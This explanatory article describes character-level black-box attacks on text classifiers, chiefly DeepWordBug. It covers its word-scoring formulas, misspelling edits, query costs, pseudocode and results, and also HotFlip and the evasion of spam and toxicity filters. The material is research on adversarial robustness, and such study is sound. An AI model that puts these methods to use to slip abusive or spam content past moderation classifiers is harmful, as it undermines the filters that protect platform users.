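# Character-Level Black-Box Attacks on Text Classifiers and the Plausibility of the Text They Produce

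## What is a character-level attack on a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. A character-level attack changes the spelling of a text so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, although a person would still choose the right one. The attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes single characters, or swaps two adjacent ones. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, distinguish these attacks from word-level attacks, which replace, add or remove whole words, and from sentence-level attacks, which generally insert a new sentence. Most of the research dates from 2017 onward. By then neural networks had become a common way to build text classifiers, and researchers already knew that such networks could fail on slightly altered images.

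### Classifiers and tokens

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters label email as spam or legitimate. Sentiment classifiers label reviews as favorable or unfavorable, or sometimes rate them on a five-step scale. Topic classifiers sort news stories or questions by subject; AG's News, a dataset common in this literature, has four topics (World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) lists further uses on social media platforms, including detecting hate speech, rumors, clickbait and misinformation. In these settings somebody often stands to gain from a wrong label. For example, an abusive post labeled harmless stays up.

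Most text classifiers compute a score for each label, usually a probability, and report the label with the highest score. First, software has to split the text into tokens, the units the model processes, and turn each token into numbers.

In a word-based model the tokens are words. The developer fixes a vocabulary in advance, and each word in it gets its own list of numbers, called an embedding. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a movie-review classifier of this kind with a vocabulary of 10,000 frequent words and 128 numbers per word. Every word outside the vocabulary goes to a single placeholder, the unknown token. A word-based model therefore receives exactly the same input for "hexrt" as for "herat", and nothing in that input connects either string with "heart". (There are exceptions. A vocabulary drawn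 from lower-cased news might well include the Afghan city of Herat.)

In a character-based model, each character is a token, usually encoded as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that character and 0s everywhere else. Such a model needs no unknown token for misspelled words, and some developers chose it hoping it would handle typos better. Many current language models instead split text into pieces of words, so a misspelling usually produces a different, and often longer, sequence of pieces.

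### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. But even a small edit to a text can change the correct answer. If an attacker changes "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie" and the classifier switches from positive to negative, the classifier is right and the attack has failed.

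An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns a particular wrong label, such as "Sports" for a story about a war. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same.

Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. One such computation shows which parts of a text the output is most sensitive to. A black-box attacker can only submit text and see the output. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the DeepWordBug attack, gives the example of Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. Users can query the model freely but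 cannot inspect it, because it runs on Google's servers. Gao and colleagues argue that most deployed classifiers work this way, so black-box attacks are the more realistic threat.

A black-box attacker may see the classifier's scores or only its labels, and the difference is large in practice. An attacker who sees scores can tell that an edit helped if the probability of "spam" falls from 0.95 to 0.80, even though the label is still "spam". An attacker who sees only labels gets the same label back for nearly every edit, until one changes it. DeepWordBug needs scores, so a service that returned only labels would block the attack in its published form, but would not block every black-box attack.

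### From pixel distances to edit distance

The formal definition of an adversarial example came from work on images. Write F for the classifier, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. The attacker looks for an x′ such that

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ < ε

or, in a targeted attack, F(x′) = t for a chosen wrong label t. The expression ‖x′ − x‖ₚ is an Lₚ norm, a way of boiling down all the pixel changes to a single size:

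‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the Lₚ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an attacker under an L∞ limit can change every pixel a little. The so-called L₀ norm counts how many pixels changed.

The formula does not include the correct label. Instead, it uses the size limit ε, on the assumption that if the change is small enough, people will see the same picture and the correct label will stay the same. This assumption is reasonable for images. *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) points out that any value from 0 to 255 is a valid pixel. Making a pixel slightly lighter leaves a meaningful image that looks unchanged.

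Image classifiers can be attacked with small numerical changes, but this method is hard to apply to text because letters are symbols, and an "a" can't be made two percent more like a "b". Computers store letters as numbers, but the difference between two codes means nothing to a reader. Embeddings are numerical vectors, but Papernot and colleagues found that they could not adjust them freely because only finitely many points in the space correspond to words, so a small step usually lands on a point that represents no word. Moving to the nearest real word gives legal text, but Gao and colleagues note that this word may have an unrelated meaning. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, applied the image method almost directly to a character-based classifier and got gibberish.

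Readers can see changed letters, even when there are only a few. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, therefore allows changes that readers notice, as long as the changes do not affect their judgment of the text. This is a looser standard than requiring changes to go unnoticed.

Gao and colleagues put edit distance in the place of the Lₚ norm. The edit distance between two strings, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the least number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The condition on the attack becomes

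F(x′) ≠ F(x) and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is the edit distance and ε is now the edit budget, a whole number of edits for the entire text.

Turning "heart" into "hexrt" takes one substitution, x for a, so the distance is 1. The distance from "heart" to "herat" is 2, even though the change looks like a single typing slip, because swapping two letters is not one of the three permitted operations. A single insertion or deletion would change the word's length, and a single substitution would change only one position, but these words have the same length and differ in two positions. Deleting the "a" and inserting it again after the "r" makes the change in two edits.

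The standard way to compute the distance is to fill in a grid. Each cell holds the smallest number of edits needed to turn the letters of "heart" up to that row into the letters of "herat" up to that column.

| | (empty) | h | e | r | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **h** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **e** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
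| **r** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **t** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Every cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 only if the two letters differ. For example, the cell in row "a" and column "a" is 1 because "hea" becomes "hera" with one inserted letter. The answer for the full words is in the bottom right corner.

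The Damerau–Levenshtein distance is a variant that counts a swap of neighboring characters as one edit. Gao and colleagues use the plain Levenshtein distance, which counts a swap as two edits, so it uses twice as much of the budget as any other character edit. Both versions only count edits, while the readability of a text within the budget depends on which letters changed and in which words. For readability, Gao and colleagues relied on psychological research showing that people can read text with a few jumbled words.

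### Earlier attacks

People were fooling text classifiers well before anyone fooled neural networks. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* described spammers who wrote "vi@gra" to hide a telltale word, then studied a different trick, padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Their filters, trained on half a million Hotmail messages, added up a weight for each word and compared the total with a threshold. One of their attacks needed only the label the filter assigned. The attacker takes a legitimate message and changes it word by word toward a spam message until the filter labels it spam. Because this message is barely over the threshold, any dictionary word that changes the label back when added must be a "good" word. With about 4,300 queries, this produced lists from which 20 words got half of the blocked spam past one type of filter. A more thorough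 search reduced that to 9 words but took about 69,000 queries. A label-only black-box attack on text therefore existed thirteen years before DeepWordBug, though it targeted much simpler models and made the messages longer.

The first attacks on neural text classifiers were white-box. Papernot and colleagues used gradients to choose replacement words for a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71 words, made the network misjudge all 2,000 reviews in its training set. The altered reviews read poorly. One begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", with "Excellent" in place of "I". Papernot and colleagues left grammar and black-box attacks on recurrent networks to future work.

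Samanta and Mehta ranked words by gradient, then removed adverbs, inserted words or swapped in replacements from a list of synonyms, genre-specific terms and typos. They allowed a typo only if it was an English word, such as "god" for "good", reasoning that readers would notice other typos and any spell checker would find them. Accuracy on a set of movie reviews fell from 74.5% to 32.6%, and the altered reviews scored an average of 0.92 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals. The similarity score deserves some caution because, in one of their own examples, replacing one real word with another changes a vampire film from "a real winner" to "a real whiner", which reverses the reviewer's opinion.

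Liang and colleagues also used gradients to find the phrases that mattered most to a character-based classifier. They then inserted, removed or modified text, sometimes with a misspelling such as "flim" for "film".

Of these white-box methods, the most similar to the later black-box attacks is HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which works on single characters. Because a one-hot vector has a slot for every character in the alphabet, the gradient has an entry for every character that could appear at each position, including those that don't. The estimated gain from replacing character a with character b is the entry for b minus the entry for a. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to rank every possible substitution in the text. In the best-known example, the classifier labels a news item about the South African township of Soweto marking its hundredth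 birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changes the label to Science/Technology with 95% confidence.

HotFlip could alter up to a tenth of the characters in a text. Within that limit, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the items tested. The classifier was character-based, a type that was supposed to handle typos. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that one edit could move the network's internal representation of a word close to that of an unrelated word. For example, "loral", a misspelling of "local", ended up nearest to "moral".

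They also tested people, which few of the early papers did. Crowd workers sorted 600 news items by topic, half of them altered, and their median accuracy was 87.5% on the clean items and 85.7% on the altered ones. This is decent evidence that the edits left the topic recognizable, but it doesn't show whether the workers found the text normal or noticed the tampering.

### The gap that black-box methods filled

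HotFlip is efficient because it uses the classifier's gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The attacker could instead query the classifier with every possible edit and compare the scores, but for a 200-character news item and an alphabet of 70 symbols, this takes about 14,000 queries for a single substitution. Random edits require fewer queries, but when Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a black-box attacker that used them, it did far less damage than HotFlip.

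Character-level attacks can also be made by hand. Huq and Pervin recount that Hosseini and colleagues lowered Perspective's toxicity scores in 2017 by putting dots or spaces inside abusive words or swapping their letters, without any calculated method for choosing the edits. Perspective now scores the original examples as highly toxic, according to *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025).

Gao and colleagues describe earlier methods as inapplicable in a realistic black-box setting. This is fair to the gradient-based attacks but a little unfair to Hosseini's insertion of dots and spaces and to Lowd and Meek's label-only search. DeepWordBug supplied what was still missing in early 2018, an automatic procedure that finds the words a neural classifier's answer depends on, using only the classifier's scores and a manageable number of queries, and then corrupts those words with a few character edits.

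## How does DeepWordBug choose and misspell words?

DeepWordBug scores each word in a text by how much the classifier's answer depends on it. It then misspells the words one by one, starting with the highest-scoring, until it has used up the edit budget. It queries the classifier only to compute the scores. When misspelling a word, it picks letters at random and, in the published algorithm, never checks whether the label has changed.

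### Scoring the words

A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of a change without making it. If a small change turns the i-th input xᵢ into x′ᵢ, the output F moves by roughly

ΔᵢF(x) ≈ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

which is the size of the change times the gradient. A black-box attacker cannot compute the gradient, and two words have no natural numerical difference to multiply it by, so Gao and colleagues make the change and look at the result: submit the text with the word, submit it without the word, and subtract one score from the other. This takes more queries than a gradient would, but it needs only the scores that the classifier returns.

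The paper defines four such scores. P(text) is the probability that the classifier, given that text, assigns to the label it chose for the original. The original has n words, x₁ to xₙ, and x′ᵢ is a string outside the classifier's vocabulary.

| Score of word xᵢ | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | P(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − P(x₁ … x′ᵢ … xₙ) | The drop when an unknown word takes the place of xᵢ and everything else stays |
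| Temporal Head | P(x₁ … xᵢ) − P(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) | What xᵢ adds to the words before it |
| Temporal Tail | P(xᵢ … xₙ) − P(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ) | What xᵢ adds to the words after it |
| Combined | Temporal Head + λ · Temporal Tail | Both, with a number λ that sets the weight of the tail |

Replace-1 is the most direct of these scores. It replaces xᵢ with an unknown word, which is also what a misspelling does to a word-based model, so the query tests the attack's effect in advance. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's vocabulary, since a string of junk letters will almost certainly be missing from it. In an earlier version of their paper, Gao and colleagues deleted each word instead of replacing it, and they treated deletion as a competing method. The extended version includes Replace-1 among their own scores.

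The temporal scores follow the way a recurrent network reads text, one word at a time. In Gao and colleagues' example, "this film has a special place in my heart", the head score of "special" is P("this film has a special") minus P("this film has a"), so it leaves out "place in my heart". Omitting later words can matter a lot. If a classifier correctly labels "this film is not good" as negative, the head score of "not" may well be small, because the word it negates hasn't appeared yet. The tail score of "not" compares "not good" with "good" and should pick up the difference. But the tail score leaves out everything before the word, so the tail score of "good" compares that one word with an empty text. The Combined score is meant to get the benefits of both.

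The earlier version of the paper also recommends the head score as quick to compute, because a recurrent network can produce the scores for all the words in a single pass. This requires access to the network's output after every word. A remote service returns only one result per submitted text, so a black-box attacker loses this advantage and has to submit "this", then "this film", then "this film has", and so on. OpenAttack, a toolkit with its own implementation of DeepWordBug, submits the beginnings of the text one by one in this way.

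The Temporal Tail score did the most damage on average to the word-based network that Gao and colleagues tested, while Replace-1 did the most to the character-based one.

### The number of queries

Replace-1 takes one query per word, plus one for the unaltered text. An attacker who only wants the ranking can skip the extra query, because P of the full text is the same in every subtraction. The Combined score needs about twice as many queries. For both scores, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, or O(n).

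In the data that Gao and colleagues used, the average AG's News item has about 41 words and the average Enron email about 190. DeepWordBug therefore needs roughly 40 queries for a news item, compared with about 14,000 for trying every single-character substitution. The exhaustive search would find the best single edit, whereas DeepWordBug finds only which words are worth editing and changes their letters at random. Against a character-based model, the attack scores characters instead of words, so n is the number of characters and the number of queries is several times higher.

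Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) write in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* that ranking words at one query each is still among the most widely used methods in black-box attacks on text. The method also works on classifiers that aren't recurrent networks. When they combined it with synonym replacement, a word-level attack, a classifier built on the language model Llama 3 mislabeled 98% of the film reviews it had originally labeled correctly.

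Belde and colleagues tried to reduce the number of queries needed to rank words, but their best method for attacking DistilBERT, a small language model, cut the total by only about 15%. The film reviews averaged 215 words, so plain ranking took around 215 queries per review, about half of the 425 that a successful attack needed in total. An alternative called BinarySelect removes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal hurts the classifier's prediction more, and repeats the process on that half until a single word is left. For 215 words this takes about eight rounds of two queries, but it finds only one word, and an attack usually needs several. The whole attack took 484 queries with BinarySelect, more than with plain ranking. The best method first finds the most important sentence and then ranks the words inside it. It needed 362 queries, and its success rate was 98%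 instead of 99%.

### Misspelling the words

DeepWordBug alters each chosen word with one of four character edits. Gao and colleagues illustrate them with "Team" and "Computer":

| Edit | What happens | Team | Computer | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Two adjacent letters change places | Taem | Comptuer | 2 |
| Substitution | A random letter replaces one letter | Texm | Computnr | 1 |
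| Deletion | One random letter disappears | Tem | Compter | 1 |
| Insertion | A random letter appears in the word | Tezam | Comnputer | 1 |

The attacker picks one kind of edit for the whole run. Random letters are good enough against a word-based classifier because almost any misspelling becomes the unknown token.

The exception is a misspelling that happens to be another word in the vocabulary. Gao and colleagues call this a collision and consider it very unlikely. There are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, possible seven-letter strings, and a classifier's dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words, in which case at most one seven-letter string in 160,000 is a word. But this is the probability for a string picked at random. A misspelling is a small edit of a real word, and other real words are often just as close, especially when the word is short. Deleting one letter from "heart" gives "eart",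 "hart", "hert", "heat" or "hear", and three of those five are English words. The argument is much stronger for long words, because few real words are one edit away from a word like "computer". After a collision, the classifier receives a different known word instead of the unknown token, which may or may not help the attacker.

All the misspellings of "Team" and "Computer" keep the first and last letters in place, but the algorithm doesn't require this. One altered email in Gao and colleagues' paper contains "hte" for "the" and "woulg" for "would".

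Against the character-based classifier, DeepWordBug used only substitution, always replacing a letter with a space. In a news item about a trial in Saudi Arabia, "could" became "co ld" and "reform" became "ref rm". QData, the research group that published the attack's code, later added an option that replaces a letter with a homoglyph, or look-alike character, and describes it on the code page as the best performing of the edits.

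### The loop

The extended version of the paper puts the pieces together in a short algorithm. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

```
for each word i in x:
    score[i] = S(i, x)
sort the words by score, highest first
x' = x,  cost = 0,  j = 1
while cost < ε:
    edit the j-th word on the list in x'
    cost = cost + cost of that edit
    j = j + 1
return x'
```

S is any of the four scores, and ε is the edit budget. In the earlier version of the paper, the attacker set the number of words to change. The extended version counts edits instead. This makes no difference for substitution, insertion and deletion, which use one edit per word, but it does for swaps.

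To see the loop at work, take the sentence about the film again and a classifier with two labels, positive and negative. All the probabilities below are invented. Suppose the classifier labels the original positive with probability 0.95, and that replacing each word in turn with an unknown word gives these results:

| Word | P(positive) with the word replaced | Replace-1 score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
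| this | 0.93 | 0.02 | 6 |
| film | 0.92 | 0.03 | 5 |
| has | 0.95 | 0.00 | 8 |
| a | 0.96 | −0.01 | 9 |
| special | 0.71 | 0.24 | 2 |
| place | 0.88 | 0.07 | 3 |
| in | 0.94 | 0.01 | 7 |
| my | 0.90 | 0.05 | 4 |
| heart | 0.62 | 0.33 | 1 |

Set the budget to 2 and use substitutions. The cost starts at 0, which is below 2, so the attack edits the top word, and "heart" becomes, say, "hexrt". The cost is now 1, still below 2, and "special" becomes "spzcial". With the cost at 2 the loop ends and returns

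this film has a spzcial place in my hexrt

The algorithm has not submitted this text to the classifier, so it cannot determine whether the label has changed. If the scores added up, the probability of "positive" would be 0.95 − 0.33 − 0.24 = 0.38 and the label would now be negative. But scores need not add up, because the attacker measured each one with all the other words intact. In a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough to keep the label positive. Each word then gets a low score, although misspelling both would change the label.

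### What a swap does to the count

Now run the same attack with swaps. The top word is still "heart", and swapping two of its letters gives "herat". As a swap has an edit distance of 2, the cost goes from 0 to 2 in one step and the loop ends, with "special" untouched:

this film has a special place in my herat

If "herat" isn't in the vocabulary, the probability of "positive" is the 0.62 from the table, so the attack fails. A reader sees one typing slip in this version and two in the other, but both use the whole edit budget. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance counts a swap as one edit, so it would have left room for a second swap.

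Gao and colleagues used a budget of 30 in their main experiments, which allows 30 substitutions but only 15 swaps, because each swap counts as two edits. They found that swaps did less damage than the other edits at equal budgets. In one of their examples, two misspellings in a spam email, "nwes" and "thuosands", lowered the classifier's spam score from 1.00 to 0.14. Those two swaps have an edit distance of 4 by their measure.

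Swaps also expose a small flaw in the loop. Before each edit, it checks that the total edit distance is below the limit, but not whether the next edit will exceed it. With a limit of 3, the first swap brings the total to 2, which is still below 3, so a second swap can bring it to 4. An even limit such as 30 avoids the problem. The published code also has a setting called "power", which QData describes as the number of modified tokens and equates with the edit distance, but for swaps the edit distance is twice that number.

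### The missing stopping test

The algorithm queries the classifier only in S, the scoring function. After ranking the words, it edits them in a loop without querying the classifier again, and continues only while the cost is below ε. So the attack can't stop when the label changes. It keeps editing every text until the cost reaches ε, even if misspelling one word would have been enough to change the label.

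Suppose that in the invented example the label does turn negative after "hexrt" and "spzcial". With a budget of 5, the algorithm would carry on through "place", "my" and "film" and return something like

this fklm has a spzcial plxce in mj hexrt

The last three misspellings don't help the attacker, and they make the text harder to read. Removing a word with a negative score, like "a" in the table, makes the classifier more confident in the original label. If the budget is large enough to reach such words, misspelling them could undo some of the attack's effect.

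The scoring queries already provide some of the information needed to stop earlier. In a word-based model, the Replace-1 query for "heart" gives the classifier the same input as the finished text with only "heart" misspelled. If any of those queries had returned a wrong label, the attacker would have known before editing anything that one misspelling was enough. For attacks that need more than one word, a stopping test takes one query per edit. With a budget of 30, that adds at most 30 queries to the roughly 41 needed to score an average news item, and fewer if the attack succeeds early.

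Gao and colleagues don't explain the omission, but it fits the way they measured success. They plotted the classifier's accuracy against the maximum edit distance, and using the full distance on every text is convenient for such a curve. Their definition of an adversarial example also requires only that the edit distance stay within the budget, so a text with 30 edits qualifies as well as a text with one. The omission would matter more to someone using the attack, who wants the least conspicuous text that works.

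Implementations of DeepWordBug differ on this point. QData's code page describes the power setting as an upper bound in one place and as the number of tokens to be modified in another. According to the page, the attack modifies every word if that number exceeds the length of the text. OpenAttack follows the published loop, with a default of five words, then makes one final query to check whether the attack worked and returns nothing if it didn't. This query filters out failed attacks but does not reduce the number of edits in successful ones.

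The research group's successor, a Python framework called TextAttack, changed more. Its DeepWordBug has an edit distance limit of 30 but skips stopwords (very common words such as "the") and never edits the same word twice. By default it uses all four kinds of edit and keeps the version of each word that works best, so it queries the classifier during editing as well as before. According to TextAttack's *Search Methods API Reference*, the search stops when it reaches its goal or runs out of options. This kind of stopping test is now usual. In the attacks that Belde and colleagues describe, the attacker moves to the next word only if the last change did not succeed.

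TextAttack's version, which tries several misspellings per word and stops at the first wrong label, will usually need fewer edits than the 2018 algorithm, which makes as many edits as its budget allows. A low average number of edits for "DeepWordBug" in a later paper may therefore be due as much to TextAttack's search as to the method that Gao and colleagues published.

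## Why did misspelling some words change the classifier's answer?

A word-based classifier doesn't recognize a misspelled word, so it replaces the word with an "unknown" token and answers from the remaining words. DeepWordBug changes so many answers because it misspells the words that count most toward the current answer. Gao and colleagues explain their results this way, and most of their experiments fit. But the unknown token can itself favor one label, and the attack also worked on classifiers that read single characters, which have no such token.

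### The drop in accuracy

Gao and colleagues attacked two kinds of network on eight datasets. The word-based network was a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network designed to retain information over long stretches of text. Being bidirectional, it processes the text both forward and backward. The character-based network was a nine-layer convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the text. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun designed it in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) and also assembled seven of the datasets, which cover news, encyclopedia entries, questions, and Amazon and Yelp reviews. The eighth was the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email.

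The attack could make up to 30 edits in each text, all of them substitutions, so it could misspell up to 30 words. Two baselines made the same kind of edit, but one placed its edits at random and the other used gradients to place them, which requires white-box access.

The table shows percent accuracy on four of the datasets. The DeepWordBug column uses the Temporal Tail score for the word LSTM and Replace-1 for the character network.

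| Dataset | Network | No attack | Random | Gradient | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (4 labels) | Word LSTM | 90.5 | 89.3 | 48.5 | 21.3 |
| | Character | 90.0 | 82.4 | 62.3 | 30.8 |
| Amazon reviews (2 labels) | Word LSTM | 95.5 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 42.6 |
| | Character | 95.2 | 93.4 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| DBPedia (14 labels) | Word LSTM | 98.7 | 95.2 | 74.4 | 28.5 |
| | Character | 98.4 | 95.8 | 92.9 | 74.9 |
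| Enron email (2 labels) | Word LSTM | 96.4 | 67.8 | 76.7 | 25.8 |
| | Character | 95.6 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 76.4 |

The paper reports that accuracy fell by an average of 68% for the word LSTM and 48% for the character network, relative to their original accuracy. On AG's News, for instance, the word LSTM's accuracy fell 69.2 percentage points from 90.5%, a relative decrease of 76%. Across all eight datasets, its average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 27.1%, and the character network's fell from 83.8% to 44.3%. The reported average decrease for each network comes from the scoring function that worked best on it. An attacker who used Replace-1 on both would have achieved decreases of 63% for the word LSTM and 49% for the character network.

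For gradient-based edits on the AG's News word LSTM, Gao and colleagues report a fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 48.5% but list the decrease as 10.13% instead of 46%. The next row correctly lists 10.13%, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong place. Fixing the error raises the gradient baseline's average decrease from 16.46% to about 21%. DeepWordBug still comes out far ahead on the word LSTM, but its lead is smaller than the published average suggests. On the Enron emails, the gradient baseline reduced the character network's accuracy more than any of DeepWordBug's scoring functions did.

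A budget of 30 also covers very different shares of the text in different datasets. Gao and colleagues point out that it covers only 16% of the words in an average Enron email. It covers about three quarters of the 41 words in an average AG's News item. The fall to 21.3% is therefore weak evidence that a few misspellings are enough to change the classifier's answer, although the paper also reports many successes on AG's News with a budget of 5.

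The random baseline on AG's News is odd for the same reason. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, even though the attack apparently misspelled three quarters of the words. Perhaps a few intact words are usually enough to identify the topic, or perhaps the random attack picked some words more than once and so misspelled fewer of them.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Fool Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), the workshop version of the paper, reports a more convincing experiment with longer texts. The attack changed 20 words in each film review and lowered accuracy from 87% to about 26%. The reviews averaged 216 words, so it changed fewer than one word in ten. Changing 20 words chosen at random left accuracy at 84.4%.

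### How a word disappears

A word-based network reads almost every misspelling as the unknown token, so it receives the sentence from the earlier example as

this film has a [unknown] place in my [unknown]

and has to judge it without "special" and "heart". A person recovers both words from the remaining letters. The network can't, because the letters are gone before its first calculation.

If this account is right, it should hardly matter how the attacker misspells a word, as long as the result is not in the vocabulary. Gao and colleagues found this when they attacked a word-based LSTM on AG's News using each kind of edit in turn. Its accuracy fell from 88.45% to 12.28% with substitution or insertion, 14.06% with deletion and 14.77% with swapping. Substituting two letters in each word instead of one lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 11.90%. By contrast, choosing which words to misspell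 made a difference of nearly 60 points on the film reviews.

Gao and colleagues repeated the attack on models with different dictionary sizes and concluded that vocabulary size does not affect the result either. The words a larger vocabulary adds are mostly rarer, correctly spelled ones, so it is no more likely to include a random misspelling such as "spzcial". A spelling corrector does help, because it can restore the original word before the text reaches the classifier.

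The misspelled texts also fooled networks that the attacker had never queried. Gao and colleagues made adversarial examples with one LSTM and tested them on others trained for the same task. Some of these networks processed text in one direction and others in both, and their embeddings were either learned from scratch or started from GloVe, a published set of word embeddings. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. The unknown token helps explain this, because none of the networks has an entry for "hexrt", even though each has its own embedding for "heart". The networks must also rely on many of the same words, or a ranking made with one would be of little use against another.

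This lets an attacker target a service that hides its scores by training a similar classifier, using it to rank the words, and sending only the finished text to the service. But the test covered transfer between LSTMs, so it isn't evidence that the attack would work as well against a network that reads characters.

DeepWordBug first erases the words that support the classifier's current label, so the surviving words tend to be neutral or to favor another label. For example, a lukewarm review that calls a film "beautiful but slow, thin and overlong" reads as negative once "beautiful" is gone. Missing evidence alone would tend to make a classifier unsure. If the attack erased every word, all texts of the same length would look identical to the network, and it would have to give them all the same label. On AG's News, where the four topics are equally common, that label would be right about 25%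 of the time. The attack reduced the word-level LSTM's accuracy to 21.3% on AG's News and to below 50% on the two-label tasks in the table.

### When the unknown token takes sides

In real data, the unknown token can itself carry meaning for the classifier. Gao and colleagues found that 70% of the unknown words in the Enron email occurred in spam, which makes sense because spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters. A network trained on such mail can learn to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam. Misspelling a word then not only removes that word from the input but also shifts the classifier slightly toward the spam label.

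Several misspellings can have a large combined effect even if each has a small one. If spam and legitimate mail contained equal amounts of text, an unknown word would be 70/30, or about 2.3, times as common in spam. A simple filter that treated every word as separate evidence would multiply the odds of spam by this ratio for each unknown word, so ten misspellings would multiply them by almost 5,000. An LSTM doesn't calculate this way, but it can learn the same association between unknown words and spam.

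One of the paper's examples, a legitimate email that asks about "mapping the east texas gas system to the carthage curve", may show this. The attack misspelled 14 of the email's 23 words, and three others, including "objection", were already missing from the vocabulary. The network's spam score rose from 0.00 to 1.00. This answer may not be very foolish, since a message with that many misspellings does look like spam.

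The random baseline supports the same explanation. Random misspellings cut the word LSTM's accuracy on the Enron email dataset by 30%, from 96.4% to 67.8%. On the other seven datasets, they never cut it by more than 11%, and usually by far less. Random edits don't target the words that matter most to the classifier, so much of the damage on Enron probably came from the unknown token itself.

A spammer needs spam to pass as legitimate, but Gao and colleagues say that on this dataset the attack is better at making legitimate mail look like spam. It can still make spam look legitimate, as it did with the email containing "nwes" and "thuosands". A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, although only the second helps a spammer.

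Accuracy can differ greatly between labels. In one set of Gao and colleagues' results, the word LSTM still classified 60% of the positive texts correctly but only 20% of the negative ones. They suggest that a biased unknown token may be the cause, which is plausible but would need to be confirmed by a test with an unbiased token. Alternatively, some labels may depend on fewer words than others.

The bias may also help explain why the network assigned such high probabilities to its wrong answers. On the Enron email, it gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9 for 90% of the successful adversarial examples. A filter that set aside uncertain cases for a person to check would have missed most of them.

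Still, the attack can work without a biased token. Gao and colleagues found very little bias in AG's News, yet the word-level LSTM had one of its largest drops in accuracy on that dataset.

### Why character-based networks failed too

A network that reads characters keeps the letters of a misspelled word, and should in principle be able to tell that "reform" and "ref rm" are related. Zhang and colleagues hoped their network would learn misspellings naturally, but noted that their experiments offered no explicit evidence that it did. DeepWordBug's results suggest that it mostly didn't, at least for misspellings aimed at the most important places. A lack of training data is unlikely to be the reason, because the network whose accuracy fell from 95.2% to 46.4% on Amazon reviews was trained on 3.6 million of them.

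DeepWordBug replaced letters with spaces in this network's input, which works because of how the network encodes characters. Zhang and colleagues encode each character as a one-hot vector over an alphabet of 70, but a blank as a vector of zeros. Each detector in the first layer covers seven characters at a time. It multiplies the input by its learned weights, adds up the results and passes on the total only if it is positive. A vector of zeros adds nothing to the total, so replacing a letter with a space removes that letter's contribution.

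A detector that has learned to respond to "reform" might add 0.2 for each of the six letters in its proper place and subtract a fixed 1.1 (these numbers are invented). The intact word gives 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1, which the detector passes on to later layers. "Ref rm" gives 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, which becomes 0, so the detector passes on nothing. A real network has hundreds of overlapping detectors, and some will still respond to "ref" or "rm", so the misspelling erases the word only partly, rather than completely as it would in a word-based network.

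A misspelling can also give a word a different meaning to the classifier, which can be worse than erasing it. A character-based network computes a separate vector for each string, and a misspelled word's vector may be near that of the wrong word, as "loral" was near "moral". In another example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, "owered", from "lowered", was closest to "powered" and "empowered", which nearly reverses the meaning. They chose examples in which the original word was not among the five nearest, so the list doesn't show how often this happens.

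Having a separate vector for every string also gives the attacker more inputs to try. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of "beautiful", which can become 201 different strings when one letter is inserted inside it. A word-based network maps nearly all of these to the same unknown token, so the attacker has in effect one option, while a character-based network treats them as 201 different inputs, any one of which might change its answer.

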